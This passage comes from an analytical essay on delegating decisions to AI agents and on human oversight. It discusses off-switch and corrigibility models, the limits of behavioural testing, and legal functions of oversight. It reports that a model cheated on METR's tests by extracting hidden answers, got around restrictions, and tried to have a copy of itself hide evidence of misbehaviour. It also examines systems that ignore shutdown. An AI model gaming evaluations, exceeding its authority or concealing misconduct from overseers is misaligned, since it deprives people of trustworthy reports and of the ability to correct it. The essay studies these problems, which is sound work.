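- The proxy omits at least one attribute that people value, and all the attributes compete for limited resources.
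- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad. This holds, for example, if each further gain in an attribute is worth less and less compared with the resources it uses, and a few technical conditions are met.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do that much damage.
- The agent keeps pushing the proxy towards its maximum, and nobody changes the goal or stops the agent.

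The last condition limits how far the theorem applies to today's agents. An agent that books a holiday stops once the booking is made. The theorem fits open-ended assignments better, such as running a recommendation system or raising a company's sales indefinitely. A language model is also trained on a great deal of text about what people value, so it may take account of things its instructions omit. And the theorem doesn't show when the losses begin, so moderate use of a good proxy may be entirely beneficial. For the accuracy argument, the theorem mainly shows that better optimisation isn't always an improvement, since a more powerful optimiser in the example would just get from 20 to 14.1 sooner.

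One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to make the agent leave unchanged every attribute the proxy leaves out. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but it is hard to keep an agent from affecting many things that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is for a person to check the state of the world at regular intervals and either update the proxy or switch the agent off. If the agent can waste resources, even these checks can't guarantee improvement, because it could sacrifice a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue between two of them. The only safe policy is then to switch it off at once. If the agent doesn't waste resources, the person can guarantee improvement by choosing a proxy made up of the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. In the example, those are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach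 5. At that point no trade would help, and the person should switch the agent off.

That person needs to see what is happening to diversity and well-being, but doesn't have to be better than the system at recommending videos. Seeing those effects is difficult when the designers left them out of the system's goal because they were hard to measure. The agent must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and must not prevent them from changing its goal. Researchers use models of deference to study whether an agent would let people do that.

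In theory, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, provided the person always picks the attributes that currently matter most and least for their cost and the agent holds all the others fixed. The paper acknowledges that each requirement is hard to meet even on its own.

### What good behaviour in tests leaves open

A company could try to avoid these problems by testing an agent thoroughly and releasing it only if it behaves well. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well such tests can predict an agent's behaviour in situations they did not include. In the ideal case they assume, observers know exactly what the agent does in the tests and how each choice turns out. The agent has correct beliefs about the test environment and always picks the option it expects to work best.

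One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which has two possible levels. The developers consider using the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes blood pressure at the first level. In testing, 40% of patients had that level naturally. The table shows the share of patients who do well under two models of how the disease works.

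| Situation | Treatment A | Treatment B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the tests, under either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the second drug, under model 1 | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug, under model 2 | 80% | 40% | A |

Both models fit the test results perfectly, because they differ only about what would happen if a drug moved a patient's blood pressure from its natural level to the other one, and nobody observed that. An AI using model 1 and an AI using model 2 will therefore make the same choices in every test but opposite choices once patients take the drug. Running the same tests on more patients would not show which model is right.

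Bellot and colleagues also prove exactly when observers can rule out a choice in advance. In this simple case, they can rule out treatment A if

P(B works and blood pressure is at the fixed level) − P(A works and blood pressure is at the fixed level) > P(blood pressure is at the other level)

where all three probabilities come from the tests. The left side is B's lead among patients like those the AI will meet, and the right side is the share of patients who could conceal a surprise. Here the lead is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and the right side is 0.6, so nobody can rule out A. If 90% of the test patients had been at the fixed level, the same lead would have been enough. Tests in several relevant environments narrow the possibilities further. But if the agent knows that something has changed and the observers know nothing about how, another theorem shows that its past behaviour rules out no choice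 at all.

These results show what is logically possible, but a surprise may still be improbable. The theorems also leave out what developers can learn by examining a model's internals. The problem isn't limited to agents, since the medical AI in the example makes only one choice per patient. It is probably more serious for agents, though, because their own actions can take them into situations that no tester thought of. A predictor that meets an unfamiliar case gives a bad forecast, but an agent may act on its mistake and end up in an even less familiar situation.

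### Scores that depend on human judgment

The best-known measure of agents' ability is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates.

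| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with its standard setup, and it considers none of the three figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares 270 hours to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

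The model's output was the same in all three rows. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20 because they depend on what counts as doing the task, which people had to decide. The cheating is also a small example of a proxy failing, since passing the tests stood in for doing the work. An automatic scorer that missed the cheating would have credited GPT-5.6 Sol with an enormous advance.

The 11.3-hour figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it refers to a 50% success rate, and few employers would delegate important work to an agent that fails half the time. If errors occurred at a constant rate, an agent with that time horizon would complete 90% of tasks that take a person about 1.7 hours, and 99% of tasks that take about ten minutes, though real agents may not follow that curve.

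METR found the overt cheating reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous behaviour. METR would worry more if future models seemed much better behaved, since they might have learned to evade monitoring. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR concluded that no ordinary test before release could settle whether a model is evading monitoring, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

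Agents can also pass tests without cheating and still produce work that isn't good enough to use. METR (2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives models real problems from open-source software and checks their solutions with automated tests. Four maintainers from three of those software projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests.

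The maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written solutions that the projects had already adopted, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68% to account for this inconsistency. The models' adjusted acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points lower than their pass rate on the tests. Some of the rejected solutions were merely untidy, while others broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem.

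The study may understate what the agents can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of meeting the standard. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, and current models may do considerably better. OpenAI has pointed out that the tests are also sometimes too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one particular solution.

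An earlier and smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), shows what the tests missed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 programming tasks and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its solutions, including four that had passed, and found none ready to use. The four that passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or faulty documentation. A person had to finish the agent's work, but it was still useful. METR estimated that repairing a passing solution would take a person about 26 minutes, while the whole task had taken the original programmers 1.3 hours on average.

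Software is among the easiest agent work to score automatically. If test scores overstate the quality of code, automatic scores for work that has no tests are unlikely to be more accurate. Claims that agents outperform people at such work will depend on human evaluators, at least until other AI systems prove to be reliable judges.

### Ability and authority

Some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR were attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get around restrictions. An agent can complete a task and exceed its authority in the same run. If the score measures only task completion, a reviewer who stops the agent from using a password without permission will lower the score. As in the case of the judge and the carers, the measure leaves out a harm. A developer can add a penalty for exceeding authority, but someone has to specify what the agent had authority to do, which is hardest for tasks that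 nobody fully specified in advance.

The strongest reply to this is that agents are improving very quickly at open-ended work. METR (2026) has found steady exponential growth in time horizons, and OpenAI reports better results on longer and more complex tasks. METR's 2025 study suggested that agents might improve at goals such as documentation and clear code as fast as they improve at passing tests, though from a lower level, and that AI judges might eventually provide the training signal that tests can't. The agents whose research papers the original authors rejected were also early versions, and later ones may soon be much better. An agent that understands people well enough could notice that an instruction omits something important and ask about it, which many human employees fail to do.

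This reply is convincing against anyone who thinks agents will remain bad at such work. Premise 1 may well become true of many open-ended tasks, and longer time horizons suggest that agents are already avoiding or repairing more of their errors. But premise 4 is about the kind of work, and improving the agent does little to make the work resemble diagnosis. We still wouldn't know how the holidays the traveller didn't take would have gone. Greater ability may also make the worst errors worse, since people give more permissions and longer assignments to agents that have done well. And it doesn't show that human review makes an agent's work worse, because the experiments behind premise 2 hardly ever tested review of a long series of actions.

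People can make premise 4 truer by changing what they delegate. An agent that reorders a clinic's supplies could work under limits people set in advance, as the insulin system did, with a fixed list of products, a spending cap, orders that staff can cancel, and a monthly count of shortages and waste. A trial could compare the agent alone, the staff alone, and the staff reviewing the agent's orders. If the agent alone did best, the clinic would have good evidence for dropping the review of each order, though it would still need someone to set the cap and read the monthly count.

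## When a less accurate overseer is still worth keeping

Whether a clinic should have someone approve each order depends on how serious the mistakes are as well as how many there are, as the override formula showed for reviewers of yes-or-no answers. Researchers who worry about powerful AI have asked more generally when a system that is trying to help people should let them overrule it. Three formal models address this question, and each supports the accuracy argument under some assumptions and undermines it under others.

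### The off-switch game

A robot that has to fetch coffee can't do it once somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes removing that reason by making the system uncertain about what people want.

In their game, a system is considering an action that would bring a person a payoff of U. The person knows U, but the system knows only how likely each value is. It has three options:

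- Act at once, for a payoff of U.
- Switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The payoff is U if the person approves and 0 if the person vetoes it.

The system's only aim is to make the person's payoff as high as possible. Compared with the better of acting and switching off, waiting changes the expected payoff by

gain = average of [U × A(U)] − max(average of U, 0)

where A(U) is the chance that the person approves an action worth U. A person who never errs vetoes only harmful actions, so the gain can't be negative. It is positive whenever the system thinks the action might be good and might be bad, even if it is almost sure that the action is good. A designer can use the same formula to decide whether to give someone a veto, provided the probabilities are right.

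Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −60 with probability 0.1, and blocking it is worth 0. Without oversight, the expected value is 9 − 6 = 3. With an overseer who errs with probability p, whether the action is good or bad, it is 9(1 − p) − 6p = 9 − 15p. Oversight therefore raises the expected value as long as p is below 40%. An overseer who is wrong 30% of the time raises it from 3 to 4.5, even though she lowers the share of correct decisions from 90% to 70%.

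The result changes a great deal with the chance and size of the bad outcome. The good outcome is worth +10 throughout this table.

| Chance of the bad outcome | Loss if it happens | Value of acting unchecked | Oversight pays if the overseer errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 3 | 40% |
| 1% | 60 | 9.3 | 5.7% |
| 0.1% | 60 | 9.93 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 600 | 3.9 | 38% |

When disaster is both unlikely and limited, few overseers are accurate enough to help, and the accuracy argument for removing them is right. But if a disaster is one-tenth as likely and ten times as bad, an overseer needs almost the same accuracy as before to be worth keeping.

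Deciding whether to remove the overseer also requires knowing how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. An agent with a 1% chance of disaster per task will still complete 300 test tasks without one about 5% of the time, and those tests would also provide no evidence of how bad the disaster would be. The insulin system is a good candidate for working without review partly because clinicians cap the size of its mistakes in advance, while an agent with broad permissions has no such cap.

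The example treats the overseer as equally likely to err on every action, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. They set the chance of approval at 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is the action's value and β measures how error-prone the person is. With β = 10, the overseer would wrongly veto 27% of the actions worth +10 but approve only 0.25% of those worth −60. She would be wrong about 24% of the time overall, and oversight would be worth 6.6. If she erred 24% of the time on both kinds of action, oversight would be worth only 5.4.

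If the system's uncertainty about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain has a simple form:

gain = σ² × R − |μ| × C

R is the average rate at which the chance of approval rises with U, and C is the chance that the person overrules the system's best guess. The second term is what the system would lose if the switch went off at random. The gain therefore shrinks as the system becomes more certain and as the person's decisions depend less on U. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Putting a big red off switch in the back seat would be irresponsible, because the car's software can work out what to do and the toddler can't.

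Making a system very unsure of itself doesn't solve the problem. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that an overly uncertain system will defer too often to be of much use.

### Overruling a fallible person

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) comes closest to a mathematical version of the accuracy argument. In its model, a person gives a robot an order at each step, and the robot can obey or do something else. The robot doesn't know the person's preferences but learns about them from the orders. It represents those preferences as weights on the features of each action, such as the price of a hotel. The person sometimes orders the wrong thing, especially when the options are about equally good.

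An obedient robot can do no better than its orders, but a robot that acts on its best estimate of the person's preferences can use earlier orders to recognise a mistaken one. Milli and colleagues prove that, on average, the robot that estimates preferences never does worse than the obedient one, and does better if the person ever makes mistakes. The more error-prone the person is, the greater this robot's eventual advantage, although it also takes longer to learn from them.

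The proof assumes that the robot's model includes every feature the person cares about. Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models did not match the person's preferences, with ten possible actions at each step. Robots whose models included irrelevant features still did better than an obedient robot, and they disobeyed less than a robot with the correct model. Robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too much, and some did worse than they would have by following orders.

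Suppose Alice always prefers the quieter of two hotels, which is the more expensive one on 80% of her trips. She orders the right hotel 90% of the time. A robot that takes noise into account can learn to book the right one every time. A robot that considers only price infers from her orders that she likes expensive hotels, and books the more expensive one on every trip. It will be right 80% of the time, so Alice would be better off if it obeyed her.

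A test could easily miss the problem. If the test included only trips on which the quiet hotel was more expensive, the robot that has information only about prices would score 100% and Alice would score 90%. Under the accuracy argument, the robot should then ignore her orders.

Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey its first few orders and check whether any set of preferences in its model would make sense of each one. If there often isn't one, the robot should keep obeying. In their simulation, a robot that used ten orders for this check did better than one without it when the model was missing features, and equally well when none were missing. The check wouldn't help Alice, though, because a model with only prices can explain any choice between two hotels as a preference for lower or higher prices.

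"Should Robots Be Obedient?" concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until then. This is sensible advice, but it leaves open how anyone would know that the robot's model of human preferences is complete enough. A high test score doesn't show that it is if the test cases leave out the same feature as the model.

### Delegating everything and delegating one thing

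In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) model a person who must choose between making a decision herself and handing it to an agent. She is uncertain how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its aims match hers, and how wide its reach is, meaning the range of options and situations open to it. They argue that people often sensibly delegate to someone whose aims differ a little from theirs, such as a financial adviser who charges more than the client would like.

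Delegating every possible decision is a much stronger commitment. If the agent shares the person's aims, she must totally trust its beliefs, meaning that whenever she learns that it expects some quantity to be at least t, she also expects that quantity to be at least t. Herrmann and colleagues prove that if the agent's aims may differ from hers, her preferences must match the agent's once she learns what it believes and wants. An agent can be far more accurate than she is and still fail this requirement.

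One of their examples concerns a weather forecaster who always gives the chance of rain as 60% or 40%. A person thinks that it always rains after a forecast of 60% and never after one of 40%, but she has no information of her own and would put the chance at 50%. Somebody offers her a bet that pays 1 if it rains. At a price of 0.55 she would decline, while the forecaster would accept only on days when it does rain, and would gain 0.45 each time. Whatever the price, she does at least as well by letting the forecaster decide as by deciding herself.

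But suppose the bet costs 0.90 and is valid only on days when the forecast is 60%. It always rains on those days, so she should take the bet, but the forecaster would turn it down. She can therefore delegate ordinary bets on rain to the forecaster, but not every decision that depends on rain.

Another example shows that better information may not make up for different aims. A box contains −5, 3 or 8, with equal probability, and Alice can open it or leave it. She always opens it, for an average of 2. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before he decides. If he shared her aims, he would earn her 2.33 on average. But Bob values every result at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, so he sometimes opens boxes she would want shut and leaves others she would want open. He earns her only 1.92, so she should decide for herself even though he knows more about what is in the box. (These figures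 are average payoffs because the paper's own score for Bob omits two of the gains in its appendix.)

Delegation can be profitable when aims differ in other ways. In a version with payoffs of −$400, $25, $100 and $225, Alice would never open the box on her own, because the average is negative. Bob gives large sums less weight than she does, but his extra information would earn her about $23 on average before his fee. Herrmann and colleagues set the fee at $50 and still recommend delegation, but she would then lose money on average. She should delegate if he charges less than about $23.

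Two people with the same beliefs and aims can get different results because they have access to different options. Alice has access to three boxes, with average contents of 2, 0 and −1.67, while Bob has access to the same three and two more, with averages of 2.5 and 5. If each faces one of their available boxes at random, with equal probability, and opens it unless its average is negative, Alice earns 0.67 on average and Bob earns 1.9.

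Accuracy scores usually miss both the advantages and the dangers of greater reach, because people write tests about problems that people already face. Bob can leave any box shut, so a new box can never make him worse off. An AI agent, however, may get into situations in which every option is bad, such as a negotiation that it started and can't leave without a penalty. Herrmann and colleagues mention high-stakes automated negotiations and sophisticated manipulation as examples of what greater reach might bring.

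The model allows delegating a particular task for roughly the reasons the accuracy argument gives, as long as the agent's aims are close enough to the person's, but it offers very little support for delegating everything. Herrmann and colleagues note that people can learn from trial and error whether an agent is worth delegating to, but this works less well as the stakes rise. One limitation of their model is that the person must either decide herself or delegate. She can't delegate and keep a veto, which might be better than either.

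### Vetoes that come too late

The off-switch game assumes that the system waits for an answer and that waiting does not reduce the value of the outcome. In the example that started with a value of 3, an overseer who errs 30% of the time adds 1.5. If each delay reduces the value by more than 1.5, it is better to let the system act.

A common alternative to requiring approval is to let the system act while someone watches. Suppose only half of the overseer's correct stops come in time to prevent the damage, while a needless stop still loses the whole benefit of a good action. With a 10% chance of losing 60, oversight is then worth keeping only if the overseer errs less than 25% of the time, compared with 40% when approval is required. With a 1% chance, the threshold falls from 5.7% to 2.9%. A slow overseer therefore needs to be more accurate than one who approves actions in advance.

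People can also watch only so many systems at once. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls it crucial to establish how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. *The Oversight Game* (2025) examines when to apply oversight if there isn't enough for every action. As a rough guide, the off-switch formula shows that a perfect overseer adds 6 by checking an action with a 10% chance of losing 60, but only 0.6 if the chance is 1%, so spreading attention evenly over all actions would waste most of it.

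### Vetoes based on too little information

The person in the off-switch game knows exactly what the action is worth, which is unrealistic if the system knows things that she doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side different information. In its example, a person wants an AI to help her delete some files, and the AI asks another agent to write the code and then checks it. The person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy code, which works on 1.0, or modern code, which works on 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

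| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks for permission without describing the code, the person's best policy is to approve only on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. Removing the person's veto over some actions therefore improves the result, even though she reasons perfectly. But if the AI tells her which code it has and lets her decide, the average is 2, so in this case giving her better information helps more than reducing her authority.

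Garber and colleagues also prove that if either side knows everything the other knows, that side can decide alone without loss. This is probably the strongest theoretical support for the accuracy argument, since a doctor who reads the same prepared vignette as an AI may have nothing to add. But the result assumes that the AI shares the person's aims and makes the best use of what it knows.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives an example in which a sensible overseer would approve a disastrous action. A warehouse robot proposes a fast grasp that is worth 430 if the rack is sound and −840 if it isn't. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket is about to give way, but the operator can't see this and knows only that there is a 30% chance of a hazard. Given what she knows, the expected value of the grasp is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49,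 so she would approve it. She would intervene only if the chance of a hazard were above about 34%. The robot predicts that she would approve, and asking carries a penalty of 100, so it goes ahead without asking and the stack falls.

The failure disappears if the operator understands that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, because she then treats the question as a warning and stops the grasp. Tong calculates that this would be worth 96 more on average than never asking, after subtracting the cost of the questions. A high error rate among reviewers may therefore be partly due to how the system presents its proposals. The remedy depends on the robot having the same goal as the operator, because a system with a misspecified goal might not ask when it should.

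The AI can also misunderstand the human. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives the example of Rob, an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks her payoff is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If Rob has a chance ε of mishearing yes as no, or no as yes, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so a chance of just over 1.2% makes asking worse than booking. When a system is already confident, it expects to gain so little from deferring that a small chance of misunderstanding can make deferring worse than acting alone.

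Neth adds that a system may not value Alice's answer even if it hears her perfectly. The theorem behind the off-switch game assumes a system that maximises its expected payoff and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. A system that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to ask, because the answer could mislead it. Uncertainty alone may therefore not make a system accept a veto, but that doesn't show that the veto would be worthless to Alice.

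### When the system's model is wrong

A veto is most valuable when something is wrong with the system, but the same fault may make the system ignore the veto. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) makes this objection to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which the system learns what people want from what they do. The off-switch game is based on this approach.

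In Carey's example, a system chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. A person who knows the risky option's actual value recommends one of the two. In 10% of systems, a programming error has turned a minus sign into a plus, so these systems calculate that the risky option is worth either 2 or 54 and take it whatever the person recommends. This loses 50 in 5% of all cases. Averaged over all cases, that is a loss of 2.5, which is more than the other cases could make up.

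A shutdown button doesn't help if the system can choose whether to obey it, because the faulty system calculates that carrying on is better whatever the person does. If the system is built so that it has to obey the button, the person can recommend the safe option every time and press the button if the system does something else. This earns 1 from the 90% of systems that work and 0 from the rest, for an average of 0.9. The person doesn't need any special skill at judging the options, only to notice when the system hasn't followed the recommendation.

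The 10% figure is invented, but without a button that the system has to obey, the game loses money on average whenever more than about 6% of systems are faulty. Developers now train most advanced systems instead of writing out their goals by hand, so the sign error looks dated. But training can also produce a misspecified goal, and Carey points out that other mistakes, such as wrong starting beliefs, would cause similar problems.

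The check that Milli and colleagues propose can fail in the same way. Carey imagines a system that can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. Because the person always chooses the good action, the system finds that it predicts her perfectly. It stops following orders and takes the bad action every time. If the good action were shutting down, the system would ignore every later instruction to shut down.

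*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate about whether it is a feature or a bug that such systems obey only when they calculate that they should. It is a feature if the system's model is right, as with the toddler in the car. But the system's own calculation can't establish whether its model is right, so whoever decides whether to keep the veto needs evidence from outside the system.

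Requiring a system to obey the shutdown button isn't enough if it can avoid situations in which the button works. Carey considers rewarding the system for shutting down. If the reward is large, even systems that work properly shut themselves down, and nobody benefits. If the reward equals what the system would have received by continuing, it will still avoid the button whenever doing so brings a small extra benefit. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead gives the system a small set of separate goals that together guarantee, within a version of the off-switch game, that it accepts correction. That would protect people against errors in the system's model of their preferences, but not against errors in those separate goals.

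Carey recommends a shutdown mechanism that is small and simple enough for someone to verify and would work even if the rest of the system were badly wrong. The system should also have no incentive to remove or bypass it. GPT-5.6 Sol has already tried to get around restrictions, so a developer would have to test for such an incentive too.

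## What oversight does besides raising accuracy

In the off-switch models, an overseer adds value only by improving decisions. Premise 5 of the accuracy argument, that oversight exists to raise the accuracy of individual decisions, is a narrower version of this view.

Lawmakers often have other purposes. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, name nine reasons for putting a person into an automated process, and point out that a regulator may want one there even if the system then performs worse. The table covers the six that bear most on the accuracy argument and adds steering, the power to change what a system is for. (The other three are showing that somebody has done something, preserving jobs, and helping users deal with the system.)

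| Function | What the person does | Would a more accurate AI make it unnecessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Catches wrong answers, allows for unusual cases, offsets bias | Largely, if the score covers the unusual cases |
| Keeping a fallback | Takes over or stops the system when it breaks down | No, though the need arises less often |
| Giving reasons | Explains the decision so that people can accept or contest it | No, but an AI that gave honest reasons might |
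| Respecting the person affected | Hears them out and treats them as more than a record | Disputed |
| Answering for the result | Takes the blame, pays, or puts things right | No, but a company could do it |
| Slowing things down | Approves actions one at a time | Only where errors, and not speed itself, cause the harm |
| Steering | Changes the system's goal or ends its use | No |

Michigan's unemployment agency needed human oversight to catch errors. Its MIDAS program accused people of fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unchecked, and took money from the wages and tax refunds of those who didn't reply. According to Crootof and colleagues, an audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong without human involvement, compared with 44% when a person reviewed them. The reviewers were useful, but they would have had few errors to correct if the program had been right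 99% of the time.

A human fallback gets harder to maintain as the AI improves, because people who seldom take over lose the skill. After two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system and training materials that gave pilots too little information about it. Airlines have to pay to train pilots for such failures even in years when nobody needs the training. Sometimes a second, independent program or an automatic safe stop can serve as the fallback instead.

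A prisoner refused parole needs to know which facts about him counted so that he can decide whether to appeal. Hearing that the system is right 95% of the time doesn't tell him this. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people considered legal decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved. Language models now write fluent explanations, but these may not describe what produced the decision. A human reviewer's explanation may not either, if she only signed the decision.

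Some people believe that being judged by a machine on a serious matter is degrading, however good the judgment is. A milder view is that respect depends on having a chance to be heard, which a person may or may not provide. The legal scholar Aziz Huq notes in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that users of a therapy chatbot found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged, and suggests that people claiming welfare might feel the same. On courts, a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, argues that anyone who dispenses justice should also be subject to the laws they apply, and greater accuracy would not make a program subject to them.

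### Votes and diagnoses

Suppose a model predicts the winners of elections with 99.9% accuracy. Elections are expensive, voters spoil their ballots, and officials miscount. A country could skip the vote and swear in the predicted winner, and in 999 elections out of 1,000 the same person would take office as if the election had been held.

Even a 100% accurate election forecast would be a bad reason to stop voting, because a vote decides who governs and the model only predicts the decision. The model's accuracy is measured against actual votes, so nobody could check it after the first cancelled election. Voters who changed their minds for a reason missing from the data could no longer remove a government. Candidates would have to do well in the forecast, and whoever maintained the model would gain the power that voters had lost.

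Some political theorists value elections partly because large groups of voters tend to judge well collectively. If so, accuracy does matter in an election, but the model still can't improve on the voters' judgment, because it only predicts that judgment.

One way to sort delegated decisions is by whether a right answer exists before somebody chooses. A tumour is malignant or benign whatever anyone decides, so a patient loses little if a more accurate program makes the diagnosis. Most decisions involve both questions that have such an answer and questions that don't.

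| Decision | Part that resembles a diagnosis | Part that resembles a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a city's water pipes | Which pipes are defective | Whether to start with the likeliest pipes or give every district its turn |
| Treating a cancer | How each treatment would probably turn out | Which of those results the patient would rather risk |
| A criminal trial | Whether the defendant was at the scene | Whether what he did was reasonable |
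| Running a recommender system | What a user will click on | Whether the system should pursue clicks |

Letting the public settle every part of a decision can make the results worse. Huq reports that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from the community, it went back to having people choose where to look, and they found far fewer. Residents were entitled to decide which districts came first, but they could have done so while the city kept using the program to find the pipes.

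A prediction of someone's choice should not replace the choice. Even if a model can predict with 99% accuracy which of two treatments a patient will pick, her doctor should still ask her. Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that the doctor's duty at that point is to enable the patient to act for herself. If she cannot choose, for example because she is in a coma, accuracy matters again, because a prediction of what she would have wanted may be the best guide available.

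Of these functions, steering is the most like voting. Better predictions of healthcare costs would not have corrected the mistake at Obermeyer's hospital, which should have been predicting illness. Steering requires people who can see what the system is doing and have the power to change its goal. They don't need to be involved in every case, just as a country can control its government without holding a referendum on each decision.

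### Choices with no best answer

An AI that weighs everything correctly could settle the vote-like part as well only if there is a best option to find. The philosopher Kangyu Wang argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) that some choices don't have one. The standard example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French forces against the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. He found neither option better, even with a good idea of what would follow from each.

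The student's two options probably weren't exactly equal. Philosophers test for equality by improving one option slightly. If the two were equal, learning that he could contribute a little more to the war than he had thought would make going the better choice, but he would probably be as torn as before. Options like these, where neither is better and they aren't equal, are called incommensurable.

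An optimiser that works with a single score cannot represent this. It multiplies an option's performance on each objective by a weight and adds up the results. Either one option scores higher, or the scores are equal and any improvement to one of them breaks the tie. Pareto optimisation discards an option only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, and it returns the rest unranked. Wang observes that this method can't tell a hard choice from an easy one, since preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake would both stay on the list.

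Wang's practical example is the allocation of donated livers. Sending them further gives the sickest patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but it takes longer and may cost lives. Suppose there are three policies:

| Policy | Deaths per year | Gap between regions in the chance of a transplant |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1,000 | 10 points |
| Q | 1,030 | 4 points |
| R | 1,040 | 8 points |

A computer can reject R because Q is better on both counts. But it can't choose between P and Q without being told whether closing the gap by one point is worth five deaths. In the American study that Wang describes, researchers simulated hundreds of policies, ruled out the inferior ones, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

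This argument may not hold if hard choices do have a best answer that people just don't know, as a minority of philosophers think, because a better AI might then find it. Wang also accepts that the argument about optimisers doesn't apply directly to a language model, which can consider several objectives and describe a choice as hard, but describing a choice as hard doesn't resolve it. Wang thinks that people often resolve hard choices by deliberating until they form a preference, and that an AI could do the same only if it could change its own objectives, which might be a dangerous ability to give it.

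Not every hard choice needs a person. Someone torn between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona can toss a coin, and so can an agent. When the stakes are high, the choice belongs to whoever has to live with it or has authority over it, and that is often not the reviewer. A doctor, for example, has no more right than a machine to decide whether Sartre's student should leave his mother.

### Who answers for the result

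In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. The captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode, which removed safeguards he didn't know about. The indicator showing which station controlled the steering was too small for the helmsmen to notice. Crootof and colleagues recount that the Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

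The researcher M.C. Elish calls a person in the captain's position a "moral crumple zone". As a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the people who designed and bought it. Crootof and colleagues add that American judges regularly hold the human in the loop liable for accidents involving robots. Supporters of the accuracy argument are right that a reviewer with no real power may serve only to absorb blame. Keeping such a reviewer would be unfair to her and would take pressure off the people who could fix the system.

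Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out what real control would require. They wrote mainly about weapons, but meant their account to apply to things like self-driving cars too. Someone who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on is in the loop but controls very little. They propose two necessary conditions:

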